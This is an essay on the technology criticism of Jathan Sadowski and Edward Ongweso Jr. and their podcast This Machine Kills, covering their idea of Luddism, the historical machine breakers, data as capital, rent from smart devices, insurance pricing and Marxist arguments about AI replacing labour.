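# The Luddite technology criticism of Jathan Sadowski, Edward Ongweso Jr. and This Machine Kills

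## The authors, the podcast and what they mean by Luddism

Jathan Sadowski and Edward Ongweso Jr. are critics of the technology industry who host the podcast This Machine Kills. Sadowski is a social scientist at Monash University in Melbourne, and Ongweso writes about technology and finance from Brooklyn. Both call themselves Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, and mean it as praise. For them, Luddism means judging a machine by whom it serves and whom it harms, and being willing to refuse it or take it apart.

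Their field is political economy, the study of how ownership, power and production shape one another. A political economist studying a warehouse robot would ask who bought it, what happened to wages after it arrived, and who could have stopped the purchase. They constantly use two terms from Karl Marx, capital and surplus value. Capital is money or assets that someone invests to get more back. A person's $1,000 in savings becomes capital when they spend it on yarn and a weaver's wages, hoping to sell the cloth for $1,200. Surplus value is the value workers produce beyond their pay. If a weaver adds $200 of value in a day and is paid $120, the owner keeps the other $80. Marx argued that all profit comes from this surplus. Most non-Marxist economists reject the theory. In an otherwise admiring review, *Jathan Sadowski, The Mechanic and the Luddite*, Forelle (2026) regrets that Sadowski stays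 so close to Marx without reflecting on the theory's weaknesses.

Sadowski comes from a family of tradespeople. He told Justin Hendrix in *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism* (2025), an interview for Tech Policy Press, that his father was a shipyard electrician and his stepfather a carpenter and mason. He was the first in the family to go to college. At high school in South Dakota, he persuaded his science teacher to teach him to weld during lunch. He has written two books. He said that *Too Smart* (2020) gave readers conclusions about the harm digital technology does, while *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025) is meant to teach them how to reach such conclusions themselves.

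Ongweso is a journalist. According to the Turbulence Podcast's biography of him for *Episode 15*, he was a staff writer at Motherboard, the technology section of VICE News, from 2019 to 2023, and then a guest columnist for *The Nation*. He joined the magazine *Logic(s)* as columnist and finance editor in 2023, and became a senior researcher on AI at Security in Context a year later. He also writes a newsletter, *The Tech Bubble*.

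### This Machine Kills

The first episode of This Machine Kills, about technology companies and the police, came out on 8 August 2020. Kevin Crane, who reviewed Sadowski's second book for the socialist website Counterfire, remembers the launch as part of a new wave of left-wing writing about technology during the pandemic lockdowns, and describes the hosts as a Marxist academic and an anarchist journalist. Most full episodes run well over an hour. The hosts interview a guest in some, often an author or a union organiser, and discuss a company filing or the week's news in others. Listeners fund the show through the subscription site Patreon, where subscribers get a premium episode every week. The first premium episode appeared in October 2020. By late August 2026 the show's feed held 494 episodes, including short previews of the premium ones.

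The hosts bill the show as "agitprop against innovation and capital". Agitprop, a contraction of agitation and propaganda, is political art or talk that aims to move people to act, so listeners shouldn't expect balance. The fourth episode, on the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, is titled "Zuboff is a PSYOP". The phrase "against innovation" seems to conflict with Sadowski's insistence that the historical Luddites did not oppose innovation. The first episode of 2021 helps explain it. In that episode, the hosts drew up a "conceptual hit list" of ideas they wanted to destroy, including innovation, disruption, entrepreneurship and flexibility. They oppose the business creed that treats whatever investors fund as progress, but they want to examine a new machine before judging it.

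### What the Luddites broke, and why

Sadowski defined Luddism in the 2021 essay *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, which The Conversation published and Monash Lens, his university's magazine, reprinted. He begins with the word's use as an insult. The consulting firm Accenture had warned healthcare companies that too much caution about AI would create "a luddite culture". People still use the word this way. In July 2026 the column *Luddites, Deploying Junk Science and Scaremongering, Are Winning the Debate* (Harsanyi, 2026) applied it to opponents of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI.

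Sadowski instead proposes that Luddites treat technology as a political and economic matter, which people should scrutinise and govern democratically. In this view, no technology is sacred, and each is worth having only to the extent that it benefits society. The essay's practical proposals are milder than the name "Luddism" suggests. Sadowski wants public institutions to manage data as a collective good, and the largest technology firms to be broken up under antitrust law.

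He supports the definition with three historical claims. The first is that the Luddites chose their targets, smashing the machines of owners known for low pay, unsafe work or a faster pace and leaving others alone. The second is that they understood the machines. The third is that they did not oppose innovation as such, because many of the machines they broke had been around for decades or longer, and the Luddites rose up only when owners began using the machines to displace and disempower workers.

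The second of these is the least disputed. The Luddites were artisans with first-hand knowledge of their trades. Sadowski borrows a phrase from the historian David Noble, who wrote that they grasped "technology in the present tense", meaning that they judged a machine by its immediate, material effects. This is a strength, but also a limit, because it gives little weight to how cheaper cloth might benefit other people twenty years later.

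The other two claims depend on which Luddites one has in mind, because the name covers at least three trades in three regions.

In the Midlands the machine breakers were framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-worked frame invented by William Lee in 1589. They objected to hosiers (the merchants who supplied the work) who cut rates, took on untrained labour, and flooded the market with cheap stockings cut and sewn from wide pieces of knitted cloth. They did not want to abolish the frame, which was their living. Many knitters rented their frames, so a single workshop could hold frames belonging to several hosiers. One newspaper of the time reported that breakers smashed four of the six frames in one house and spared the two whose owners had not lowered pay. Sadowski's picture of smashed and spared machines standing side by side fits this well, but in the interview with Hendrix he sets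 it in a factory full of power looms, which belongs to a different trade and county.

The croppers of Yorkshire are a harder case for Sadowski. They finished woollen cloth by cutting the nap with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. Two machines threatened them: the gig mill, which raised the nap, and the shearing frame, which cut it. Sadowski cites the historian Adrian Randall, who says the gig mill had been in use for more than a century, but workers still kept it out of some districts. A Tudor statute had banned gig mills, and the croppers spent years asking Parliament to enforce it, until Parliament repealed the old woollen laws in 1809. *The philosophy of Luddism* (Randall, 1986) is also about woollen workers in the West of England between about 1790 and 1809, before the risings and far from Yorkshire. The shearing frame was fairly new and did the cropper's own job, and it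 is unclear whether a kinder owner would have made it less of a threat.

In Lancashire the machine was the power loom, which threatened cotton weavers who worked at hand looms. In the spring of 1812, crowds attacked steam-loom mills at Middleton and Westhoughton and burned down the one at Westhoughton. Edmund Cartwright had patented his power loom in 1785, so Sadowski is right that it had existed for decades, but few mills used it yet. Food prices contributed as much to the anger as the looms did. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, a short account in the history magazine Origins, is sympathetic to the Luddites and calls them skilled technologists, but it also lists shearing frames and mechanical looms among the "disruptive new technologies" that they opposed.

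Eric Hobsbawm drew the distinction that Sadowski needs in his 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers*. Some workers broke machines to put pressure on an employer, much as later workers would strike, and had nothing against the machines themselves. Others did oppose a labour-saving device, but Hobsbawm thought they were concerned about jobs and their customary standard of living, not technical progress in the abstract. E. P. Thompson examined the croppers' case further in *The Making of the English Working Class*, the 1963 history that did most to restore the Luddites' reputation. He described proposals to introduce the machines gradually while finding other work for the displaced men, and to tax machine-dressed cloth for the benefit of the unemployed, which show that the croppers were not opposed to machinery itself.

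The third claim therefore holds in a narrower form. None of the three groups opposed new machines in general. The knitters had no objection to theirs, while many croppers and weavers objected to a particular machine, whoever owned it, at least until somebody offered them decent terms. This difference matters for anyone who wants to use Luddism today, because ownership explains much of the harm a machine does, but some of the harm comes from what the machine is for. A mill owned by its workers could still have put the neighbouring croppers out of work.

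Parliament made frame breaking a hanging offence in 1812, the army hunted the Luddites down, and the factory owners won.

### The mechanic and the Luddite

Sadowski's 2025 book is named after two figures, the mechanic and the Luddite, and he wants his readers to be both. The mechanic knows how a machine works and how to fix it, while the Luddite knows why someone built it, whose purposes it serves and when to take it apart. A critic who lacks the mechanic's knowledge will believe the seller's claims about a machine, even while denouncing it, and a mechanic who never asks the Luddite's questions can keep a harmful machine running.

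Sadowski uses "mechanical knowledge" to mean curiosity about what a device does, and he does not think it requires everyone to learn to code. He thinks companies have deliberately taken away people's means of satisfying that curiosity. His example is the tractor maker John Deere, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in January 2025. He says farmers who have the skill to repair their own tractors cannot do so because the company has put legal and digital locks on them. The right to repair is therefore more important to his thinking than it may seem, because people outside a company cannot judge a machine they are unable to open.

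In the conversation with Hendrix, Sadowski moves from understanding a machine to condemning it in an order that one can write down as a test:

1. How does the machine work, once the marketing is out of the way?
2. Whom does it serve?
3. What harm does it do to people's work, their communities and society?
4. Can anyone repair it, or redirect it to a better use?
5. If the harm is beyond repair, should the machine exist?

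His answer to the last question is that such machines "don't deserve to exist". According to the publisher's description of Sadowski's *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, people may take a machine apart either to rebuild it for new purposes or to destroy it for good.

The hosts had a cruder version in December 2020, in the This Machine Kills episode "The Hammer of Ludd". They compared Luddism to the methods of Marie Kondo, the Japanese tidying consultant who tells people to throw out possessions that bring them no joy. If a technology doesn't contribute to human well-being or social welfare, they said, people should take it apart and throw it out. Under that test, even a harmless gadget would have to go if it was pointless. By 2025 the critic has to show that a technology does harm and that no repair is feasible before anyone destroys it. The later version is much easier to defend and would condemn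 far fewer machines.

### Four cases

Sadowski's most everyday example is an office worker whose boss announces that everyone will write emails or build spreadsheets with an AI tool such as Microsoft Copilot. The worker refuses, arguing that the tool makes the work worse, costs more and brings no return on the investment. Companies like to present AI as inevitable, and Sadowski thinks refusal works best before a tool becomes standard practice.

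The reasons are odd ones for a Luddite, though. They belong to the first step of the test, whether the tool works, and he himself calls them a business case. That case lasts only as long as the tool is bad. AI models have improved enormously since he gave this example in January 2025, and a worker who refused on grounds of quality then may have no argument left now. The second and third steps, about who gets the time the tool saves and what happens to the job, hold up better. But a boss can also punish an employee who refuses alone. An early 2026 episode of This Machine Kills offers a stronger model. The hosts interviewed two members of the National Union of Healthcare Workers about a contract dispute with the hospital group Kaiser Permanente over the role of AI in care, especially mental health care. A union can bargain over whether and how an employer uses a machine, which is close to what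 the croppers wanted.

In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco smashed a Waymo driverless car and set it on fire, which looks more like the Luddism of popular memory. Sadowski reads the event as a cathartic outburst by people fed up with such technology entering their neighbourhoods. He may be right about the mood, but he names no demand that the crowd made, and nothing suggests that anybody had worked through the other questions first. By his own account of 1811, the crowd was not much like the original Luddites, whom he admires for picking their targets and knowing why. He does not recommend such attacks either, and told Hendrix that the problems of technology are now too collective for smashing things to solve them and need political solutions.

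What he does recommend is the work of Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden. When companies had built algorithms on data they had obtained illegally, the commission ordered them to delete the algorithms as well as the data. Sadowski calls this the "literal destruction and disassembly of technologies". In 2022, for example, the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms that it had derived from children's data, collected without their parents' permission. (Khan did not invent the remedy. The commission had already proposed it against the photo app Everalbum in January 2021, some months before Khan arrived.)

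The result is certainly Luddite, but the reasoning is less so. These orders were issued because companies had broken the rules in obtaining their data, not, as Sadowski says, because of a social, political and economic analysis of the technology. A firm that had gathered similar data lawfully could have kept an identical algorithm, whomever it served and whatever harm it did.

Ongweso's case is the most physical of the four. On the premium episode of This Machine Kills from 12 August 2026, the hosts discussed his work with communities in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that are resisting data centres. They discussed it alongside reporting that developers in the United States were planning more than 120 gigawatts of new gas-burning power plants just to supply such centres, which would bring smog and acid rain. The whole test can be applied to this case. The harm falls on people who live nearby, and the gains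 go mostly to companies elsewhere. The fourth step matters here because cleaner power would remove much of the pollution, though that would not satisfy the hosts, who also object to the companies that the centres serve.

Sidley (2026) unexpectedly agrees with them on that last point in *Crossed Wires*, a business column in South Africa's *Daily Maverick*. Sidley argues that the problem is the companies using the data centres, not the buildings, and that local bans will probably not stop AI from expanding or curb the power of the largest firms. The warning is fair, because a company that one town turns away can build in the next.

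### Who decides

The test is a list of questions, but it doesn't specify who should answer them or how to weigh benefits against harms. The shearing frame, for example, ruined the croppers but made woollen cloth cheaper to finish. The people whose work was at stake would have rejected it, while coat buyers as a whole would probably have kept it. Sadowski wants technology to benefit "society", but that doesn't settle whether to keep the frame, because society included both groups.

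Reviewers on Sadowski's own side have noticed a related gap. Paula Lacey (2025), reviewing *The Mechanic and the Luddite* for the British socialist magazine *Red Pepper*, found only "vague allusions to 'smashing'" where the book should say what intervention would look like. She feared that an individual, abstract politics of refusal would be too weak. Crane is more forgiving and suspects that Sadowski did not want to burden his conclusion with overly specific calls to action.

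Sadowski's partial answer is that investors and executives already decide which machines exist, without having to explain to the public how they weighed its losses against their own gains. A demand for democratic control can be reasonable before anyone has worked out the procedure. But it doesn't establish what that procedure would decide, and the hosts freely pass judgment in advance.

Local votes on data centres show what a procedure might look like. In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters in dozens of American cities approved restrictions or bans on them, AFP reported in *'We're not for sale'* (2026), and the anger cut across party lines. That is about as democratic as governing a technology gets. But it doesn't solve the croppers' problem, because the voters live with the noise and the smoke, while most of the people who use the computers live somewhere else. The two sides also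 disagree about the facts. Harsanyi likens the alarm over data centres to the earlier panic over hydraulic fracturing, so for him the opponents fail at the third step, the assessment of harm, before any question of values comes up.

The other complaint is that calling Khan a Luddite makes the word too broad to be useful. As Sadowski himself says, she enforced existing laws. By that standard, every inspector who has closed an unsafe factory would also be a Luddite.

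History partly supports him, because the croppers also tried the law first and took up hammers after Parliament had repealed the statutes they relied on. The hosts call a rule Luddite only if it restricts a technology's owners rather than everyone else. In a December 2025 episode of This Machine Kills, they attacked age checks on pornography sites and Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, arguing that these measures burden users and leave producers alone.

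That definition is still too broad. A useful one would limit "Luddite" to cases in which people refuse or remove a technology because of the harm it does and the interests it serves. The votes against data centres would count, as would a union keeping an AI system out of a clinic. The deletion orders would count only by their result. The antitrust cases that Sadowski called for in 2021 would mostly not count, because breaking up a company changes who owns the machines but leaves them running.

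## Data as capital and smart devices as a source of rent

Sadowski was writing about how companies use data before the podcast began, and *Too Smart* is his book on the subject. It covers smart technology, meaning devices and systems that sense, record, connect to a network and act on data. According to Monash University's *Book release*, he argues that this technology has two aims, to extract data from everything and everybody and to extend control over them. He examines both aims in what he calls the smart self, the smart home and the smart city.

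Battista (2021) picks out examples at each scale in *When Big Brother gets smart*, a review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A fitness tracker helps its wearer get fit, but the readings may also affect what they pay for health insurance. A thermostat keeps the living room warm, but its data can help the utility company decide when to charge more. City cameras may catch a fleeing robber, but if the police put most of them in poor neighbourhoods, the crime figures will be skewed. The most vivid example of control is a leased car whose engine cut out and whose steering wheel locked on the highway because the lender had repossessed it remotely. Sadowski admits that such stories may seem hyperbolic, and although they show what the technology allows, they give little evidence of how often it happens.

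### Why data counts as capital

Companies often collect data they have no use for. In *When data is capital* (2019), Sadowski quotes Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had held senior jobs at Google and Baidu, as saying that large companies sometimes launch products "not for the revenue, but for the data", and make money from the data through a different product. Until recently, many firms deleted data or never gathered it, because storing it seemed a waste of money.

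Sadowski explains the change with two formulas from Marx, in which M is money and C is a commodity, something for sale. In C-M-C, a person sells one commodity and uses the money to buy another. A weaver, for example, sells a week's labour for wages and buys bread. The cycle ends there, because the weaver wanted the bread. In M-C-M′, an owner starts with money, buys commodities and ends with more money, as when the $1,000 spent on yarn and wages became $1,200. M′ is M plus the surplus value. The owner can then put the $1,200 into another round, and no sum completes the cycle.

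Sadowski argues that data now moves in the second way. A company uses data to build a product, the product gathers more data, and the company never has enough. But data isn't money, so he also borrows from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described forms of capital that people can turn into money only under certain conditions. A university degree is cultural capital and a network of useful friends is social capital. Either can lead to a well-paid job, but nobody can buy groceries with one. Sadowski adds data capital, which is digital information that machines can process and companies can easily pool and move.

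He prefers this to the two usual descriptions. People who call data "the new oil" treat it as a raw material lying around for someone to find, whereas somebody has to decide what to record and build the means of recording it. Sadowski would replace "data mining" with "data manufacturing". Other writers treat data as a commodity that users produce and companies sell, but a company may keep its data and never sell it. (His quarrel with the first group is narrower than it looks, because Marx already counted raw materials as a kind of capital. What Sadowski adds is that firms pile up data as they pile up money, without a particular use in mind.)

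Sadowski announces five ways of deriving value from data, and then lists six:

1. Companies profile people in order to target advertisements, score credit or charge customers different prices.
2. They optimise systems. Amazon has patented wristbands that track warehouse workers' hands and buzz when the work is inefficient.
3. Organisations and individuals manage and control things, from a city's traffic to their own diet.
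4. Forecasters model probabilities. A policing tool called HunchLab used data on bars, churches, home games and even phases of the moon.
5. Companies build products that cannot run without data, such as Uber, which needs to know where its drivers and passengers are.
6. Owners sustain the value of assets, for example by using sensors to extend a machine's working life.

"Value" in this list covers both monetary and non-monetary benefits, as Sadowski openly says. But nobody would call a person who logs their meals a capitalist, even though they also use data to control something.

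Unlike dollars, units of data are also not interchangeable. $1,200 is more than $1,000, but a million fridge temperatures are not more than a thousand medical records in any useful sense. The 2025 book seems to accept this. According to Crane, it treats data as units that cannot replace one another, so people constantly misjudge its value. This is a smaller problem for the part of the theory drawn from Bourdieu than for the part drawn from Marx.

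Sadowski concedes that the conditions for turning data into money may never arrive, in which case a company has paid for storage and earned nothing. This doesn't refute him, because a failed investment was still capital when the owner made it. But it does mean that "data is capital" describes how companies treat data and doesn't prove that the data is worth anything. A more ordinary explanation for hoarding is that, if storage is cheap, a company can keep everything at little cost for the chance of a large payoff. Owners of big archives of text and photographs got that payoff when AI developers sought training material.

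### Consent and compensation

Sadowski uses "extraction" for data that companies take without meaningful consent and fair compensation.

Consent usually means clicking "agree" on a contract that the user had no part in writing. Sadowski cites a 2012 estimate that reading the privacy policies a person typically meets in a year would take 76 days, at eight hours a day. An AI model could now summarise each policy in seconds, which makes the figure less damning, but a user who understood every clause still couldn't change one. Sadowski has good reason to think "acquiescence" is a better word for this than consent. He also compares taking data without consent to theft, which is less convincing. Copying someone's location history, unlike stealing their bicycle, doesn't deprive them of it, and the harm depends mostly on what the company does with the copy.

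To judge compensation, Sadowski asks what, if anything, people receive for their data and how that compares with what the company gains. Data brokers clearly fail this test, because they compile and sell files on people who have mostly never heard of them and pay those people nothing. He cites an estimate that the industry's annual revenue is $200 billion. Google and Facebook are harder cases because their users get a search engine or a social network in return, and he grants that some people think this exchange is perfectly fair.

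They may well be right, since somebody who relies on a free map every day gets a lot for their location data. The size of the company's gain doesn't settle whether the trade is fair, because both sides of a normal trade can gain by different amounts, and Sadowski never says how large a gap is unfair. He relies on the idea of "digital labour", in which users work for the company without pay. That idea fits writing restaurant reviews much better than taking a yoghurt out of the fridge, which the user would have done anyway.

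He also accepts that one person's data may be worth little alone, because its value rises steeply as companies pool it. If the brokers' whole $200 billion came from data about the roughly 340 million people in the United States, and the brokers paid it all to them, each person would get about $590 a year. Any realistic payment would be much smaller, partly because the brokers also have to pay their staff. Paying individuals would therefore do little to change who holds the power, which is a good reason to look for a collective remedy.

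### The smart refrigerator

The defence that users get a free service is weakest for household appliances, because the buyer has already paid. Sadowski gives the example of a smart refrigerator that records which brands a household likes, what people eat and when, and which food is running out. Its maker can use the records to send advertisements, recommend sponsored recipes or order groceries, and the police might use the refrigerator's connection to look inside the house.

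Samsung now sells a refrigerator, the Bespoke AI Family Hub, that reads food labels with AI running on remote servers and tracks eating habits, according to SoyaCincau's *Samsung’s Smart Fridge Now Reads Food Labels With Cloud AI* (2026). Sadowski was right about what the machine would record, but it is unclear whether the records earn Samsung much money.

As evidence that appliance makers profit from data, Sadowski cites a trade dispute. In 2017 the American appliance maker Whirlpool asked the US government to impose tariffs on its Korean competitors LG and Samsung, which it accused of selling too cheaply. Following *The New Yorker*, Sadowski argues that the Korean firms charged less because they were counting on the data from years of use, while Whirlpool wanted to profit from the sale itself. This strategy is plausible, but a complaint about cheap imports is weak evidence for it. The dispute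 was about washing machines, which collect far less about a household than a camera in a fridge, and firms have long cut prices to win customers. To make the case, Sadowski would need to show what LG and Samsung earned from each machine's data.

### The maker as landlord

A manufacturer can also keep earning from a machine without selling any data. Sadowski (2020) argues in *The Internet of Landlords* that makers of smart devices and owners of digital platforms collect rent, which is income from controlling access to an asset rather than from producing something.

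The software licence makes this possible, because the buyer owns the object but the maker still owns the software inside it and sets the terms of use. A farmer who has paid $100,000 for a tractor owns "a big hunk of metal and rubber", as Sadowski puts it, and rents the software that makes it run. The licence gives legal backing to the repair locks on John Deere's tractors, and lets the manufacturer charge heavily for authorised repairs and collect data on where and how the farmer drives. Sadowski calls this digital enclosure, after the fencing-off of land. He compares it to buying a house and later finding out that the previous landlord still owns the kitchen, has been recording how you use it, and will repossess it if you try to remodel.

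Sadowski prefers to compare platforms to a shopping mall, whose owner has built something useful and takes a cut of the business done there. Rent theorists call this differential rent, because it comes from an improvement to the property. The owner would rather collect absolute rent, which depends on a monopoly that the owner creates and enforces. Sadowski thinks Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing to companies and governments, already collects absolute rent. Platforms take rent in both money and data. Data can therefore be rent when a company collects it and capital once the company uses it, much as a landlord might use the rent from one house to buy another.

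Only part of what a customer pays after the sale is rent, though. Suppose an independent mechanic would fix the tractor for $200, and the authorised dealer charges $500 for identical work. The extra $300 is rent, since the farmer pays it only because of the lock. But part of a subscription pays for production, because people have to write the updates and run the servers. Sadowski allows for this when he says that rent is usually only a portion of a rentier's income, but he gives no way of measuring that portion.

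It is easier to show that manufacturers keep control of smart devices than that they collect rent from them. SoyaCincau reports that Samsung guarantees up to seven years of software updates for the Family Hub, and a fridge can easily last longer than that. Farooqui (2026) reports in *Update breaks some Samsung smart fridges, resulting in spoiled food* that one update broke some of Samsung's smart fridges and spoiled the food inside. Nobody collected rent from the accident, but it could happen only because Samsung could still alter the fridges after selling them.

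### Insurance and the price of a person

Insurers can use data to price an individual's risk. In *Draining the Risk Pool*, an essay for the magazine Real Life, Sadowski describes the devices that Progressive in the United States and Admiral in Britain use to record how, when and where people drive. Progressive wrote in 2012 that it was on its way to pricing based on "the statistics of one".

Suppose an insurer covers a hundred drivers and each crash costs it $10,000. Ninety of the drivers have a 2 per cent chance of crashing in a year, and ten have a 20 per cent chance. The insurer should expect to pay out $38,000 a year, or $380 per driver if everyone pays the same (leaving out its costs and profit). If it can tell the two groups apart, it can charge the ninety $200 each and the ten $2,000 each. The expected number of crashes is the same, but each low-risk driver saves $180 and each high-risk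 driver pays $1,620 more, if they can still afford insurance.

Insurers say the second arrangement is fairer because each price reflects the driver's own risk. Sadowski replies that they have redefined fairness to mean that nobody pays for anybody else, and that the data do not show whether a driver was at fault or unlucky. A nurse on night shifts, for example, would look risky for driving at odd hours. The insurers have a point about behaviour that people can change. Some drivers will slow down if speeding costs them money, and it is not obviously fair to make careful drivers pay for reckless ones. Sadowski wants the pool to help people whether they got into trouble through choice, circumstance or catastrophe, but many careful drivers would object to paying for other people's choices.

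His argument about where the trend leads is stronger. An insurer that could predict every crash would charge the unlucky driver the full $10,000, which would no longer be insurance. Crane notes that even senior people in the industry have voiced concern about cover that people can afford only if they don't need it. In *Total life insurance* (2024), a later academic article, Sadowski lists "hyper-personalization" and "actuarial discrimination" among six logics of insurance technology.

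Insurance also weakens the objection that one person's data is worth little. One driver's record may be worth almost nothing to an advertiser, but in the example above it is worth $1,620 a year to the driver's insurer. The insurer needs thousands of other records to interpret it.

### Ordinary capitalism with new tools

Other critics of similar devices conclude that capitalism has gone wrong or has ended. Shoshana Zuboff uses the term surveillance capitalism for a system in which companies turn records of people's behaviour into predictions and sell them. Sadowski quoted her at length and with approval in 2019, but in 2020 he objected to treating the platform business as an aberration from capitalism, because he thought it grew out of capitalism. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If surveillance is the aberration, a strict privacy law might solve the problem, but a tractor manufacturer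 would still make money from a repair lock even if the tractor recorded nothing.

The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis thinks technofeudalism has already replaced capitalism. "Profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism," he says in WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024). Cambridge Blog's *The internet of things is sending us back to the Middle Ages* (2017) had applied the feudal comparison to phones and other goods whose software the buyer doesn't own.

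Sadowski answers that capitalism has always had landlords. His example in the 2025 book, as Crane retells it, is Bill Gates, who bought an operating system, supplied it to IBM and collected royalties. That was a normal deal between two businesses. Sadowski also worries about the politics of calling rent feudal, because it implies that real capitalism, without the rentiers, would be dynamic and efficient, which is what its libertarian defenders say.

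Some of this disagreement is about words. Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, points out that the feudal label covers different complaints. Varoufakis applies it mostly to the effects of quantitative easing, in which central banks create money to buy bonds, while the economist Mariana Mazzucato applies it to the unearned income of platforms. But the Whirlpool dispute supports Sadowski's view, whatever the reason for the low prices, because LG and Samsung were using discounts to win customers from a rival, and medieval lords did not recruit serfs that way. The feudal comparison works better for the farmer who has only one authorised dealer.

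### Limits on data and public control of it

In 2019, Sadowski proposed rules on what data companies may collect, how they may collect it, where they may send and store it, and how much they may hold. He likened these to capital controls, which some countries use to restrict the movement of money. He also suggested that governments could run crucial parts of the data economy as public infrastructure, an idea he found in *The Economist*.

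He developed the public option with the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen and Meredith Whittaker, who later became president of the messaging service Signal. *Everyone should decide how their digital data are used* (2021), their comment in *Nature*, proposes that companies should control the data they create for a set period, perhaps three years, after which they would have to hand it to a public trust or delete it. The rule could also cover AI models trained on the data, much like the deletion orders that Sadowski counts as Luddism. The three compare the rule to the law on generic drugs, under which a company's exclusive rights expire. They also point to Barcelona, which set up a "city data commons" in 2017 to give residents a say over data about them.

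The authors recognise that a public trust could also do harm. They would keep the police and the military away from the trusts' data, because Singapore's police used contact-tracing data from the pandemic in murder investigations. That protection would last only as long as governments respected it.

Sadowski is less consistent about who should own the data. Battista understands *Too Smart* to say that personal information should be private property, which a person could presumably sell, though for very little. The *Nature* proposal treats data as something people hold in common, which fits better with his argument that the value of data comes from pooling it.

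The limits would also work against the trusts, because they would reduce the amount of data, and researchers would want a trust to hold a great deal. A nutritionist could learn a lot from the eating habits of a million households with smart fridges, but under the hosts' own Luddite test, someone should first ask whether the fridge ought to record them. Unlocking a tractor would take a right to repair, which neither remedy provides. For insurance, Sadowski wants a blunter rule that requires insurers to be "dumber, not smarter". A ban on pricing by time of day would protect the nurse on night shifts even if the car went on recording every trip.

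## AI as a search for value without workers

In Marx's scheme, landlords and data brokers live on value that workers elsewhere have produced. Sadowski thinks many AI investors hope to do without the workers. He says they are looking for a "perpetual value machine" that would create and capture endless surplus value without labour. The name recalls perpetual-motion machines, which inventors keep proposing although they are physically impossible. He told Hendrix that owners need workers but find them an obstacle, because workers want wages and time off and complain about sixteen-hour days.

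His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only living labour, meaning work that people are doing now, creates new value.
2. Owners want to be rid of labour, because workers cost money and resist.
3. The sellers of AI promise machines that can do everything people do to produce value.
4. The sellers are therefore promising owners as a class something they cannot have, because removing the workers would remove the source of the surplus.

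The second and third premises don't depend on the first, and only the conclusion depends on Marx's theory of value. The writer Cory Doctorow told Salon (2026) that the promoters of the AI bubble "are promising that they can replace labor", and an economist who rejects Marx could agree.

### Why one firm gains and all firms together do not

In an invented example, ten weaving firms each use up $80 of machinery a year. Each firm's weavers add $40 of new value and are paid $20 in wages, so the year's cloth sells for $120 and the owner keeps $20. In Marx's theory, machinery adds only what it cost, so looms that cost $800 and wear out in ten years add $80 to each year's cloth, however advanced they are.

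One firm then installs a system that runs its looms without weavers. For simplicity, suppose the system costs no more than the old machinery. The firm's wage bill falls to zero, but the other nine firms still set the market price, so it keeps selling its cloth for $120 and makes a profit of $40. Marx would say that this profit is value produced by other firms' workers, which the automated firm captures through the price.

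The other nine copy it. No weavers are left to add new value, and competition pushes the price down to the cost of the machinery.

| Stage | Machinery | Wages | Price of the cloth | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm employs weavers | $80 | $20 | $120 | $20 |
| One firm automates (its figures) | $80 | $0 | $120 | $40 |
| Every firm automates | $80 | $0 | $80 | $0 |

If machines also built the machines, even the $80 would eventually disappear, because Marx measures a machine's value by the labour that went into making it. He expected the rate of profit to fall well before then. If each firm spent $90 on machinery and $10 on wages, and the weavers still produced a dollar of surplus for every dollar of pay, the owner would make $10 on an outlay of $100 instead of $20.

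This can happen without any owner being foolish. As *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era* explains, Marx thought that workers' surplus was essential to profit and that each firm would bring in labour-saving technology to get ahead of its competitors. Sadowski calls the search for the perpetual value machine "quixotic". That may be true of owners as a class, but it poorly describes the firm that automates early, because an automated mill, unlike a perpetual-motion machine, could make its owner rich for years before the rest caught up.

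The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because "value" has a special meaning in it. Crane argues that capital is accumulated surplus labour, so if labour became worthless, capital would too. But the looms in the last row of the table still make as much cloth as before. People who owned automated farms, mines and mills could trade with one another and live very well, while everyone else had no wages to buy anything with.

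### Why labour?

Most economists reject the first premise. In the usual view, prices depend on how much buyers want a thing and how scarce it is, so the owners of whatever stayed scarce in an automated economy, such as land, electricity or patents, would still earn income from it.

A more technical objection concerns what is special about labour. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses a version from Ian Wright, who points out that one could equally speak of surplus oil value, surplus corn value or surplus energy value. If an economy uses 60 bushels of corn as seed, animal feed and food for the workers, and harvests 100, the arithmetic is consistent with the claim that corn creates all value and that the farmers exploit it to the extent of 40 bushels.

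A Marxist can reply that workers, unlike corn, can strike and fight owners over pay and the length of the working day. This is a good reason for a political economist to pay special attention to labour, but it doesn't prove that labour alone creates value.

AI makes the problem worse. Wright also observes that human beings can be thought of as very sophisticated machines. If a program keeps a company's books as well as a bookkeeper did, then under the theory the bookkeeper's work still counts as a source of new value and the program's doesn't. Since the work is equally good, the difference has to lie in the bookkeeper's position as a person who needs wages to live. Some Marxists would accept that, but the premise then becomes close to a definition, and nobody can use it to predict whether a company with no employees will make money.

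Forelle calls the labour chapter of *The Mechanic and the Luddite* a trenchant critique of AI and a handy crash course in Marxist thought, and finds Marx's theory more evident there than anywhere else in the book. The complaint that Sadowski doesn't examine the theory's weaknesses is therefore most serious in this chapter, where his argument that the perpetual value machine is impossible depends on the theory.

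### Potemkin AI

Sadowski has another reason for doubting that owners will get rid of workers, one that doesn't depend on a theory of value. People do much of the work that companies present as automated. In *Potemkin AI*, a 2018 essay for Real Life, he named this practice after the Russian minister who is supposed to have built fake villages to impress Catherine the Great.

His model is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing figure in a turban that Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled in 1770. Before every exhibition, Kempelen opened its cabinet to show the audience a tangle of gears and levers, behind which a human chess master was hiding. Sadowski uses the example to distinguish Potemkin AI from the more familiar "black box". A company that keeps its algorithm secret declines to explain how its product works, whereas Kempelen gave a false explanation.

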